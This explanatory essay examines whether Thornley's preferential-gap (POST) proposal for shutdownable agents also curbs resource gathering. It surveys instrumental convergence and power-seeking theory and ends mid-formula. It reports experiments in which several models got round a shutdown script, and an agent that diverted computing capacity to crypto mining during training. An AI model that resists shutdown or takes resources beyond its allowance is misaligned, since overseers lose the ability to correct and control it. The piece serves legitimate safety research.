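# Do preferential gaps stop AI agents from gathering resources, or only from resisting shutdown?

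## Why agents might gather resources, and what a preferential gap is

An AI agent is a system that pursues goals by taking actions, such as browsing the web, running code, sending messages and placing orders. People who study such agents often worry both that a capable agent will resist being shut down and that it will gather money, computing power, access and influence well beyond what anyone meant it to have.

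In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) proposes to keep agents from resisting shutdown by training them to have *preferential gaps* between longer and shorter periods of operation. An agent has a preferential gap between two options when it prefers neither, and would still prefer neither after some improvement or worsening of one of them. Thornley argues that an agent with these gaps will not give anything up to delay or hasten its own shutdown. Whether the gaps would also curb the gathering of resources depends on why an agent would gather them.

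### Survival and resources as means

The usual account of both worries goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems with quite different goals would share certain tendencies. He listed a drive toward self-protection separately from the drives toward acquiring resources and using them efficiently.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave this idea its standard form and called it the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He claimed that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, across a wide range of such goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue these aims. Survival is the easiest example, because an agent whose goal concerns the future can usually do more to achieve it if it is still running,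 and so has a reason to stay running even if it doesn't fear death.

Bostrom gives a separate argument for why agents might gather resources. With good enough technology, he says, matter and energy can serve almost any goal, and even a modest goal can use a great deal of both. His example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count, and then to check it again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if nothing else competes for the agent's effort, it has no reason to stop.

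The literature gives two reasons for an agent to gather resources, and authors seldom distinguish them. Resources can help an agent achieve more while it operates (the *achievement reason*) or help to keep it operating (the *survival reason*). Bostrom, for example, lists running faster, running for longer, and building backup systems and perimeter defences as uses for extra resources. Running faster falls under the achievement reason, while backups and defences fall under the survival reason.

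Omohundro's favourite illustration, in *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a clear case of the achievement reason. A chess robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it acquires subgoals that might lead it to break into computers and rob banks. The robot needn't care how long it lasts. Suppose that it will run for exactly ten hours, whatever it does, and makes one unit of progress an hour. If it spends the first hour acquiring a processor that doubles its speed, it finishes with eighteen units instead of ten. With only two hours left, it would finish with two units whether or not it acquired the processor. The benefit of gathering resources therefore depends on the time remaining, but the robot can have a reason to gather them even when they can't give it more time.

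Survival can also be an agent's only reason to gather resources. For example, an agent might keep a greenhouse at twenty degrees and already have everything the job requires. More money would not bring the temperature any closer to twenty, but the agent might still seek a spare power supply and a copy of itself on another server, because the greenhouse would go cold without a controller. Removing an agent's interest in staying switched on would remove this motive, but not the chess robot's.

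### From avoiding shutdown to gathering resources

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to give such claims a mathematical basis, though it concerns shutdown far more than resources. It uses Markov decision processes, which model an agent moving among a finite set of states, each with some reward. It defines a state's power as, roughly, how well the agent could do from there on average, across many possible assignments of reward. Suppose that rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent permanently stuck in a single state can expect 1/2, while an agent free to settle in the better of two states can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

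In these models, shutdown is usually a state the agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues take an arbitrary reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. They prove that, for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, most of the shuffles make it optimal to avoid the shutdown state, as long as there are enough other states where the agent could settle. They acknowledge that this is a theorem about optimal behaviour in finite models.

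They turn to resources afterwards, in the discussion. "Extrapolating from our results," they conjecture that optimal policies that give future reward almost full weight will tend to seek power by accumulating resources, at the expense of other agents. They don't prove this. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reads the passage as suggesting that shutdown avoidance will lead to resource accumulation, and notes that it comes "without extended argument".

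Thorstad considers two ways to supply the missing step. The first is that agents that like to keep their options open may need resources to do so. He replies, drawing on work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that taking everything from humans might also close options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to deal with. The second is that the theorems may already show that agents seek power, and resources are power. But power in Turner and colleagues' sense is just a good position from which to pursue one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too.

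Thorstad argues against the strong claim that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and his objections are weaker against the claim that agents will gather resources on a more ordinary scale. Still, he points to a real gap in the argument. If agents gathered resources only to avoid shutdown, then removing their motive to avoid shutdown would also stop them from gathering resources. Omohundro's chess robot is a reason to think they have other motives, because its reason for gathering resources doesn't involve shutdown.

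Thorstad also argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue something that would help it reach its goals. He says money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So an agent's other goals may outweigh the achievement and survival reasons for gathering resources.

He also doubts that we can learn much about behaviour by counting reward functions. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large closed network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep. By the same kind of argument, most reward functions would favour going there. Either the danger has an absurdly easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland much as it treats shutdown, in which case the number of states doesn't matter.

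Others think more of the original idea is right. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) models agents as maximisers of expected utility with randomly generated final goals, and concludes that there is at least an element of truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. Tarsney adds that the claim may be of little use for prediction, because we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing its goals. It is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow) also starts from randomly selected desires, and finds biases toward choices that leave less to chance and toward preserving one's desires, which is much less than Bostrom's full list.

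### What existing models do

Experiments on language models give some evidence about whether AI agents resist shutdown, though its interpretation is disputed. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the researchers told each model that its next request for a problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown and kept working between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else cut its rate to 2%.

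Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined a similar set-up in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and were not convinced that the models were trying to preserve themselves. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through a thousand episodes of each version and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even looking around the file system. With no advance warning, the model complied 7% of the time. When they told it that a shutdown notice might come and that it must allow the shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. When they made clear that shutdown outranked the maths and explained how to comply, compliance reached 100%. It remained at 100% when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. The same wording also worked on o3 and o4-mini.

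From this they infer that the models were confused about which instruction came first. A commenter beneath the post objected that a model which blocks shutdown to finish its maths is doing what the convergence thesis predicts, and that clear instructions outweigh the model's reasoning without removing it. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because on either account the model treats staying on as a means to finishing its task, which is enough to fit the thesis. The DeepMind results do count against an attachment to survival that persists despite plain instructions.

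There is less evidence on resources, and most of it shows low rates. In *SysAdmin* (2026), models showed, on average, a propensity for power-seeking in 1.82% of 2,800 completed system-administration tasks. The automated judge seems able to detect power-seeking, since it flagged all forty runs in which the researchers explicitly instructed a model to acquire extra privileges and expand its scope. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), agents rarely took shortcuts that helped with the task but broke a policy. Making the shortcut more useful or indispensable to the task raised the rate more than raising the stakes or adding an existential framing did. That pattern fits the achievement reason better than the survival reason, though the researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

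Low averages can hide serious cases. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that during reinforcement learning (training by reward), an agent named ROME diverted computing capacity to cryptocurrency mining. No one had prompted the agent to mine, and it was acting outside the limits its developers had set. They call the episode an instrumental side effect of training. The agent plainly took resources without permission, but the episode does not show what further use, if any, it had for the proceeds. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported on cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI discovered some of these cases only months later.

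### Preferences, indifference and gaps

To say what a preferential gap would change, one needs a definition of preference that applies to a machine. Thornley uses a behavioural one. An agent *prefers* X to Y if it would always choose X in a choice between the two. It *lacks a preference* if it would choose at random, sometimes taking X and sometimes Y. He does not claim that this is all anyone ever means by preference. For shutdown, what matters is what the agent does, and the word is shorthand for that. (Some other writers say that an agent without a preference sticks with whatever it already has. Thornley avoids this partly because many choices have no obvious status quo.)

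A *trajectory* is a possible life of the agent, represented as a sequence of alternating states and actions. Each state-action pair takes one timestep, and the trajectory's *length* is the number of timesteps before shutdown. An agent is seldom certain which trajectory an action will lead to, so it usually chooses between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over trajectories. For example, an action with a 70% chance of shutdown after ten timesteps and a 30% chance of shutdown after fifty is a lottery over trajectories of two different lengths.

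An agent can lack a preference between two options in two different ways. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley distinguishes them by making one option slightly better or worse and checking whether the agent still chooses at random. Suppose you have no preference between two identical envelopes, each holding three dollar bills. If someone adds a dollar to one, you will take that one every time. This is *indifference*, a lack of preference that ends when either option gets any better or worse.

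Now suppose you are choosing between pistachio and mint ice cream, an example from Thornley's paper on POST-agency. You might pick pistachio on some days and mint on others. Then the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, and you always choose mint with chips over plain mint. But you still sometimes pick pistachio over mint with chips, and sometimes the reverse. When you have no preference between two options, and improving one of them slightly doesn't give you one, you have a *preferential gap* between them.

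These preferences would be inconsistent if each flavour had to have a single number for how much you like it. Pistachio would need the same number as both mint and mint with chips, but mint with chips would need a higher number than mint, which is impossible. Thornley concludes that such numbers are an inadequate way to represent these preferences. People make choices like these easily and often. Gaps also vary in width. Adding chocolate chips to the mint may still leave you with no preference between it and pistachio, while adding raisins may make you prefer the pistachio.

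An agent whose every lack of preference is indifference has *complete* preferences. An agent with at least one preferential gap has *incomplete* ones.

### Why indifference to shutdown is a knife edge

Two theorems about shutdown depend on completeness, one from Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015 and one that Thornley published in 2024. Both imply, roughly, that a useful agent with complete preferences will usually have a preference about when it shuts down.

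Thornley's simplest version of the argument concerns an agent built to make money. To be useful, the agent must at least have preferences among lives of the same length. Among four long lives in which it earns one, two, three and four dollars, it prefers more dollars to fewer. If it lacks a preference between some shorter life and the long life with two dollars, it must be indifferent between them, because its preferences are complete. When an agent is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. The agent therefore prefers the long lives with three and four dollars to the short life and, by the same reasoning, prefers the short life to the long life with one dollar. Similar reasoning applies to the other long lives, so the agent can lack a preference between the short life and at most one of the four.

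Designers would therefore have to make the agent value early and late shutdown exactly equally. If late shutdown becomes worth a dollar more, the agent has a reason to make early shutdown less likely. If it becomes worth a dollar less, the agent has a reason to bring shutdown on, perhaps by misbehaving until someone presses the button, and an agent like that is not much use either. Even an exact tie will break as soon as the agent finds a slightly better way to earn.

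The argument shows that such an agent will have preferences about when it shuts down. Concluding that it will interfere with its shutdown button takes further assumptions, which Thorstad disputes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. One condition of Thornley's theorem is that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad replies that an agent with some respect for human wishes would care about the tampering, at least after someone had asked it to shut down. The request would also be evidence that carrying on might end badly. He gives the example of his dog, which drops something it has found on a walk when told to, even though it would rather eat it.

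Thornley agrees that a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown would be useful, and he expects developers to try to create one. He doubts they can rely on succeeding, because what counts as resistance depends on complicated facts about what people want. For example, an agent that manipulates its user to avoid shutdown is resisting, but an agent that avoids shutdown by doing good work is not. His own proposal is for the case in which the attempt fails, and it drops completeness, the assumption that both theorems share. Without completeness, the money-making agent can lack a preference between the short life and each of the four long lives while still preferring four dollars to three. Thornley calls this general pattern Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST.

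## How gaps between lives of different lengths are meant to prevent shutdown resistance

POST governs choices between lives of known length, but a deployed agent chooses between lotteries, and resisting shutdown only makes a longer life more likely. So Thornley needs an argument from POST to the agent's behaviour under uncertainty. He concludes that the agent will never resist shutdown when resisting means giving up something it values.

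Developers would have to train POST into the agent, but he expects any competent agent to satisfy most of the other conditions by default. The last premise, that resisting shutdown takes resources, depends as much on the agent's situation as on the agent.

### From lives to lotteries

Two lotteries may have no possible length in common, as when one ends after one or two timesteps and the other after three or four. POST implies that the agent lacks a preference between any possible life in the first and any possible life in the second. Thornley then assumes Negative Dominance, the condition that an agent never prefers one lottery to another unless it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. An agent that violated this condition would always pick the first lottery, even though it wouldn't pick any outcome of the first over any outcome of the second.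 Given this assumption, the agent also lacks a preference between the two lotteries.

Lotteries that share some lengths but not all are harder to compare. Let a short life last one timestep and a long life two, and suppose the agent makes money for its user. One plan guarantees a short life and $3. Another gives a short life and $2 with probability 2/3, and a long life and $5 with probability 1/3. The first plan is better with probability 2/3 and never worse, but Thornley shows a problem with preferring it for that reason by comparing six plans across three equally likely states of the world.

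| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Plan A gives a better result than plan B in states 1 and 2. In state 3 the agent has no preference between their results, because the lives differ in length. B compares with C in the same way, C with D, and so on until F compares with A. An agent that based its preferences on such comparisons would prefer A to B, B to C and eventually F to A. Thornley assumes that competent agents don't have circular preferences. He also assumes that an agent with any preferences between partly overlapping lotteries would have them in clear cases like these, and he infers that a competent agent has none.

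That last assumption looks the weakest, since training could easily leave an agent with a few arbitrary preferences. But the next steps of the argument use only the result for lotteries with no length in common. Thornley adds that developers can also train the agent directly on choices between lotteries, using the same method as for lives. Either way, the agent ends up with preferences only between *same-length lotteries*, meaning lotteries that each give some chance to exactly the same set of lengths as the other.

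### Why the agent should not pay to change the odds

POST alone allows an agent with no preference between a short and a long life to spend money to make the long one more likely. To rule this out, Thornley appeals to a principle called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts.

He illustrates it with an ice cream shop that is giving away cones and spins a wheel to pick the flavour. You have no preference between any of the flavours. For a dollar, the server will bias the wheel toward whichever one you name. Thornley claims that you will reliably keep your dollar, even if you would only have to pay when a particular flavour came up, and whether your lack of preference is indifference or a preferential gap.

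The principle compares two lotteries, X and Y, which divide into the same number of parts, each with a probability above zero and below one. The agent always chooses X over Y if it lacks a preference between any two parts of X and, by its preferences, each part of X is at least as good as the matching part of Y and at least one is better. The probabilities don't otherwise matter, so this holds even if Y makes some parts far more likely than X does.

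Thornley gives two further reasons to expect this of competent agents. First, doing otherwise can be strange. Suppose that on Mondays you can choose an ice cream flavour or let a wheel decide, and on Tuesdays you must spin the wheel but can pay a bribe to influence the result. It would be odd to be willing both to spin on Monday and to bribe on Tuesday, because if you prefer some flavours you have no reason to leave Monday's to chance, and if you don't you have no reason to pay on Tuesday. Second, training tends to remove such behaviour. A user has no reason to correct a coffee-fetching agent for picking at random between two identical cups, but does have reason to correct it for spending their money to bribe the barista for the right-hand cup.

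The principle requires more than a preferential gap, as a made-up example (not one of Thornley's) shows. Suppose an agent decides like a committee of two, preferring one option to another only when both members do. One member values pistachio at 10 and mint at 0, the other values mint at 10 and pistachio at 0, and both value a dollar at 1. The committee has a preferential gap between the flavours. If a wheel gives each flavour a 50% chance, each member's expected value is 5. Paying a dollar to raise the chance of pistachio to 90% would change that to 8 for the first member and 0 for the second. Since the members disagree about paying, the committee has no preference either way and will sometimes pay. An agent whose gaps between short and long lives worked like this would sometimes pay to resist shutdown.

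The committee's conduct on Mondays and Tuesdays is odd but not plainly incompetent. The case for expecting this condition to hold must therefore depend mostly on Thornley's argument from training, and developers should test for the condition rather than assume it holds.

### Neutrality, and a choice between allowing and resisting

Any two same-length lotteries, X and Y, can be divided by length. Each part of X is what X yields at one possible length of the agent's life. No two parts share a length, so the agent lacks a preference between them. If X is at least as good as Y at every length and better at one, the principle applies and the agent always chooses X. This is Neutrality, which means that the agent never makes a *costly shift* between lengths, a change in the odds that leaves it worse off at some length and better off at none.

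In his earlier statement of the proposal, Thornley treated a close relative of this condition, Timestep Dominance, as a second principle alongside POST. Deriving the condition instead leaves developers with less to train. Thornley also describes an unpublished derivation by the philosopher Sami Petersen that takes a different route. Petersen groups together outcomes that the agent can compare, and assumes that an option is preferable overall if it is at least as good within every group and better within one. Under POST, each group consists of lives of the same length.

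In Thornley's main example, a badly misaligned agent cares only about making paperclips. People want to shut it down, and it can let them or resist. If it resists, it gives up one paperclip at the first timestep but makes a second timestep much more likely.

| Action | Paperclips if it shuts down after one timestep | Paperclips if it shuts down after two | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
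| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips will resist shutdown, because resisting gives 1.8 expected paperclips (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2) and allowing it gives 1.2 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3). Resisting comes out ahead only because it makes a long life more likely. At each length, allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip, with 1 rather than 0 in the short life and 3 rather than 2 in the long one. So the neutral agent always allows shutdown.

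The result is the same however much the agent loses by resisting, even if it loses only a hundredth of a paperclip. But if it lost nothing, the two actions would be equally good at each length, and Neutrality would not settle the choice.

### Why the agent does not choose at random

In the example, Allow and Resist each leave some chance of a short life and some chance of a long one. They are therefore same-length lotteries, and POST lets the agent prefer one to the other. If allowing shutdown meant a short life for certain and resisting meant a long one, a POST-agent would resist about as often as it allowed shutdown, because it chooses at random between lives of different lengths.

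Thornley argues that competent agents will only ever choose between same-length lotteries. An agent would not be competent if it gave some length zero probability after one action and a positive probability after another. If it took the first action, it could never again treat that length as possible, because an agent that updates its beliefs in the standard way, by conditioning on evidence, can't raise a probability from zero. It would also be willing to bet everything it had against that length for no gain.

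The agent's belief that every action carries some chance of every length doesn't depend on POST, since an ordinary maximiser believes this too. Under POST, the agent also lacks preferences between lives of different lengths, so a shift in the odds of each length can't make up for losing the paperclip.

The argument requires the agent to compare outcomes at lifespans it thinks extremely unlikely, which a commenter on Thornley's earlier post found implausible. For example, the agent has to consider how things would go if it did something egregious and people left it running anyway. Such situations never come up in training, so training gives little assurance about how the agent will treat them. This worry is about how to instil Neutrality and doesn't affect the derivation.

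### The premise that resisting is costly

Real choices involve more than two options, so Thornley adds a condition called Maximality. The agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available option, and it chooses at random among the options that remain. So if Neutrality implies that the agent prefers even one available way of allowing shutdown to a given way of resisting, the agent will not resist in that way, whatever other options it has.

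The remaining premise, which Thornley calls "Resisting Shutdown is Costly", is that for every available way of resisting shutdown, there is an available way of allowing it that is at least as good at every length of life and better at one. He thinks this is almost always true, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could nearly always have spent on what it values. The same reasoning applies to seeking shutdown, which also uses resources, so a neutral agent has no motive to provoke people into pressing the button.

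The argument depends on whether the agent itself believes that resisting shutdown takes resources. The commenter on the earlier post doubted that developers could base training on an agent's beliefs, since those beliefs may be incoherent and hard to know. Thornley replied that developers need to know very little about them, because any agent capable enough to do well in training will believe that resisting takes resources and that it can't use the same resources twice.

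The premise limits what the agent can want. An agent that valued resisting shutdown for its own sake would find resistance better at every length, so Neutrality would lead it to resist. Otherwise its goals can be almost anything, which is why Thornley can use an agent obsessed with paperclips as an example. People can also make resisting less attractive, for instance by training in some aversion to it or by pledging not to trade with agents that resist. An aversion too weak to stop an ordinary maximiser may be enough for a neutral agent, because it only has to make resisting the worse option at each length. Thornley concedes that the premise sometimes fails, as when an agent happens to build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button.

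### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality settles a choice only when one option is at least as good at every length, and many choices are not like that. Suppose option X is worth 3 to the agent if its life is short and 9 if it is long, while option Y is worth 4 either way. X is worse in the short life and better in the long one, so Neutrality doesn't imply that the agent will choose either. The same commenter guessed, without much confidence, that an absolute constraint like Timestep Dominance would cripple an agent. Thornley correctly answered that it doesn't rule out long-term investment, but allowing good investments doesn't ensure that the agent will reliably make them, as a useful agent must.

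Under Neutrality+, the agent calculates each option's expected utility given each possible length of its life, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. X scores 12 and Y scores 8, so it chooses X. In the paperclip case, Allow scores 1 + 3 = 4 and Resist scores 0 + 2 = 2, so it chooses Allow.

The difference from ordinary maximising lies in a single factor. Write U(a, n) for the expected utility of action a given a life of length n, and P(n | a) for the probability of that length if the agent takes the action. The two kinds of agent then rank actions by these sums over all the possible lengths:

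- Ordinary maximiser: the sum of P(n | a) × U(a, n)
- Agent satisfying Neutrality+: the sum of U(a, n)

Adding utilities across lives of different lengths only makes sense if the utilities share a scale. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences among lotteries of any one length obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which gives a separate utility function for each length. These functions don't determine whether a dollar in a short life counts for as much as a dollar in a long one. He proposes that developers settle this in training, using a method inspired by the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

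The method uses two lotteries. *Early* gives an even chance of either a short life with $1 or a long life with nothing. *Late* gives an even chance of either a short life with nothing or a long life with $1. If the agent is indifferent between them, an extra dollar counts equally in both lives. The agent must be indifferent rather than have a preferential gap, so developers must also train it to choose whichever lottery is improved. For example, it should always take Early if the prize in the short life rises to $2. Thornley proves that, given two further conditions on the agent's preferences, one such comparison is enough to fix the relative scale of two lengths.

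Developers can weight the lengths unequally. If they train the agent to treat $1 at one length as equivalent to 50 cents at another, it will act as though the first length were half as likely as the second. In effect, they choose a probability distribution over lengths, and the agent behaves like an ordinary maximiser that is certain it can't change that distribution. The agent may know that it could disable the shutdown button and still give that fact no weight. Thornley counts this as an advantage over schemes that give the agent a false belief that shutdown is impossible, since a capable agent might discover the truth. He also contrasts his agents with those proposed by Stuart Armstrong and Koen Holtman, which act as though they were sure to stay on. Those agents will make long-term investments even when they will probably shut down before the investments pay off.

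The proof of Neutrality+ is easiest to follow with the numbers above, where X is worth 3 in a short life and 9 in a long one, and Y is worth 4 in either. Let A be a lottery with an even chance of a short life worth 3 and a long life worth 7. X is as good as A in the short life and better in the long one, so by Neutrality the agent prefers X to A. This holds even if X makes a long life very unlikely, so this step removes the probabilities from the comparison. Moving two units of utility in A from the long life to the short one gives a lottery A* that is worth 5 in either. The agent is indifferent between A and A* because a unit counts the same at both lengths. A* is better than Y at both lengths, so the agent prefers A* to Y.

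The agent prefers X to A, is indifferent between A and A*, and prefers A* to Y, so if its preferences are transitive, it prefers X to Y. With more than two lengths, the proof repeats the transfer until the adjusted lottery is at least as good as Y at every length. For this to work, the agent must also be indifferent to replacing part of a lottery with something it likes equally well, provided that the replacement keeps the same odds of each length. Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy this condition and transitivity by default. In the abstract of the July 2026 revision, he still presents Neutrality+ as following from POST "together with other conditions".

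An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ has complete preferences between same-length lotteries. If it meets only those options in deployment, it will, oddly, never face a choice in which it has a preferential gap. Thornley says that the gaps play an indirect role. Developers instil them in training by giving the agent choices between lives of different lengths, and the gaps later lead the agent to ignore the odds of each length.

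### Is this just bad reasoning?

Philosophers have long known that reasoning case by case can go wrong. Thornley cites an example from James Joyce, a decision theorist. A shady character asks for $10 to protect your car while you are away. Whether you come back to an intact windshield or a smashed one, you will wish you had kept the $10. That doesn't mean you should refuse, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely.

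Thorstad makes a similar objection to POST-agents, using a tax-dodger instead of a motorist. The tax-dodger reasons that he will either go to jail for not paying his taxes or he won't, and that he is better off keeping the money in both cases, so he shouldn't pay. He ignores that paying would keep him out of jail. Thorstad thinks an agent makes the same mistake if it does as well as it can at each length of life and doesn't care which length it gets, because it overlooks the possibility of extending its life and collecting more.

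Thornley replies that the motorist has a preference which the agent lacks. The motorist would rather pay $10 and have an intact windshield than keep the money and have a smashed one. The case-by-case argument fails for the motorist because it never compares those two outcomes. The matching outcomes for the paperclip agent are resisting shutdown and getting a long life with two paperclips, and allowing shutdown and getting a short life with one. The agent has no preference between these because the lives differ in length, so the case-by-case argument leaves out nothing the agent cares about.

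This defence of the agent's rationality seems right, at least if one grants the principle against costly shifts. The tax-dodger is a fool to keep the cash because he would hate to be in jail. Someone who had no preference between jail and freedom, however much money came with either, would not be making a mistake by keeping it. Thorstad's second complaint doesn't depend on the agent being irrational. Longer lives are often better for the people the agent works for, and he thinks an agent that can't take this into account will serve them badly.

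### How much of the safety tax remains

Thorstad argues that POST imposes a high *safety tax*, meaning that developers give up a lot of performance to make a system safer. He directs this argument at the training study *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), in which agents move around a small grid collecting coins. In his example, the agent's life lasts two timesteps unless it presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button because it can then collect both coins on the grid. An agent trained to be neutral picks at random between a life of two timesteps and a life of five, and does the best it can in whichever it picks.

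Both agents get the maximum score on USEFULNESS, which measures the coins an agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a life of that length. But the ordinary agent collects more coins. If the short life allows one coin and the long life two, the ordinary agent gets two every time, while the neutral agent averages one and a half. Thorstad points out that putting more coins within reach of the longer life can make this loss as large as one likes. He acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

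In this example, the neutral agent always averages at least half of what the ordinary agent gets, because it splits evenly between two lengths. With 100 coins available in the long life, it averages 50.5. With more possible lengths, it could lose a larger proportion.

Thorstad's grid also differs from deployment as Thornley conceives it, because the agent in the grid chooses how long it lives, while a deployed agent could only change the odds. This can make the loss worse, even though the agent no longer picks lengths at random. Suppose that a short life yields one coin and a long life yields 100. The long life has a 10% chance unless the agent presses a button, which costs one coin and raises the chance to 90%. Pressing yields 0.9 × 99 = 89.1 coins on average, and not pressing yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. The neutral agent never presses, because pressing leaves it one coin worse off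 at either length. On average, it gets about an eighth of what an ordinary agent gets by pressing.

Thornley answers the charge of bad reasoning by pointing out that the agent lacks a preference, so it isn't making a mistake. But its user may badly want the other 78 coins, and Thornley's answer doesn't remove that drawback.

The gaps probably affect an agent's behaviour less often than the grid suggests, because Thornley can define shutdown narrowly, as the receipt of a particular signal. A robot wrecked by a car has not shut down in this sense. Its useful life is over, but its trajectory is as long as it would have been otherwise. A neutral robot can therefore take trouble to cross the road safely, and a neutral agent can likewise pay to keep its server running. The gaps discourage only actions meant to change when the signal comes. People normally control that signal, so they can leave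 the agent on if they want another hour of work from it.

That still leaves cases in which operators don't know what a shutdown would make them lose. Suppose an operator is about to shut down an agent by mistake when it is an hour from finishing a week-long calculation. A neutral agent won't spend even a few seconds of computing time on a warning if the warning's only benefit to the agent is the extra hour. Developers could prevent some of these losses by training the agent to value keeping its operator informed, since a warning would then be worth something to the agent even if the shutdown went ahead. But they would have to anticipate what the operator might want to know, whereas an ordinary agent that shared the operator's goals would send the warning without this training.

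Whether POST is worth the remaining loss in performance depends on how likely a capable agent is to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad thinks the case for expecting catastrophic resistance is weak, so he sees little benefit in accepting that loss. Thornley offers the proposal for agents whose goals have turned out wrong despite their developers' efforts, and making such an agent less effective may not be a loss. If an agent's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, for example, everyone is better off if it doesn't extend its life.

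This drawback is harder to dismiss when an agent's own conduct affects how soon people shut it down. A neutral agent gives that effect no weight either. If it can gain something at every length by breaking the law, and the only penalty is an earlier shutdown, it will break the law. It then behaves just as Thorstad's tax-dodger does, and its user will not be reassured that it made no mistake by its own standards.

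## The resource gathering that length gaps leave in place

An agent that never gave up anything now for something better later would be of little use, so Thornley shows that neutral agents can invest. In his example, Exploit or Invest, an agent wants its user's bank balance to be as high as possible. *Exploit* adds $1 at the first timestep and nothing at the second. *Invest* adds nothing at the first and $3 at the second. Either way, there is a 1% chance that the agent shuts down before the second timestep.

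Exploit leaves the user one dollar better off than Invest in a short life, but two dollars worse off in a long one. Neither option is at least as good as the other at both lengths, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Under Neutrality+, with the two lengths weighted equally, Exploit scores 1 + 1 = 2 and Invest scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

As Thornley argues, this is a reason to think that such agents can be useful, but the calculation doesn't depend on whether the agent's goals are good. Suppose the agent cares only about paperclips. It can make one paperclip now, or spend the first timestep getting control of a second machine and make three later. The numbers are the same, so it chooses the second machine. POST allows an agent almost any goals, and most goals give it some use for money, machines or computing power.

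Sometimes Neutrality alone makes the agent gather resources. If by the end of the first timestep the second machine had made up for whatever the agent gave up to get it, taking it would be at least as good in a short life and better in a long one, so a neutral agent would always take it.

In harder cases, an agent with no rule beyond Neutrality would pick at random, so it would sometimes gather resources. The further rule that makes an agent invest reliably also makes a misaligned agent gather resources reliably, because doing so is a kind of investment.

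There seems to be no published discussion of whether POST curbs resource gathering. Thornley's papers treat resources mainly as something an agent would have to spend to resist shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad describes neutrality as removing one source of resistance, the wish to live longer for the sake of future gains, and then turns to how it reduces performance. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt came closest in a comment under Thornley's earlier post, asking about cases where an AI could seize vast amounts of power and people no longer understood what was going on, but he got no direct answer. The calculations below are therefore not from published sources unless one is named.

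### Splitting the incentive in two

Suppose an agent can either start working now or gather resources first. If it works, it makes 1 unit of whatever it values in the first timestep. It then has a 50% chance of surviving to the second timestep, where it makes 2 more. If it gathers resources, it makes nothing in the first timestep and, if it is still running, 2 + d in the second, where d is the extra output the resources allow. The resources also make the agent harder to switch off, so its chance of early shutdown falls to 10%.

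| Action | Total output in a short life | Total output in a long life | Chance of a long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Gather | 0 | 2 + d | 0.9 |

An agent that maximises expected output compares 2, the average from working, with 0.9 × (2 + d), the average from gathering, so it gathers if d exceeds about 0.22. For a *neutral+* agent, meaning one that satisfies Neutrality+, that weights the two lengths equally, working scores 1 + 3 = 4 and gathering scores 0 + 2 + d, so it gathers only if d exceeds 2. The resources must be nine times as productive for the neutral+ agent to gather them, but above that threshold it gathers them just as the maximiser would.

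The maximiser's gain from gathering has two parts. The *performance part* is what the resources would be worth if they left the odds of each length alone. The *survival part* is what the agent gains from the change in the odds. With U for expected utility and P for probability, as before, the two parts are these sums over all the possible lengths:

- Performance part: the sum of P(n | work) × [U(gather, n) − U(work, n)]
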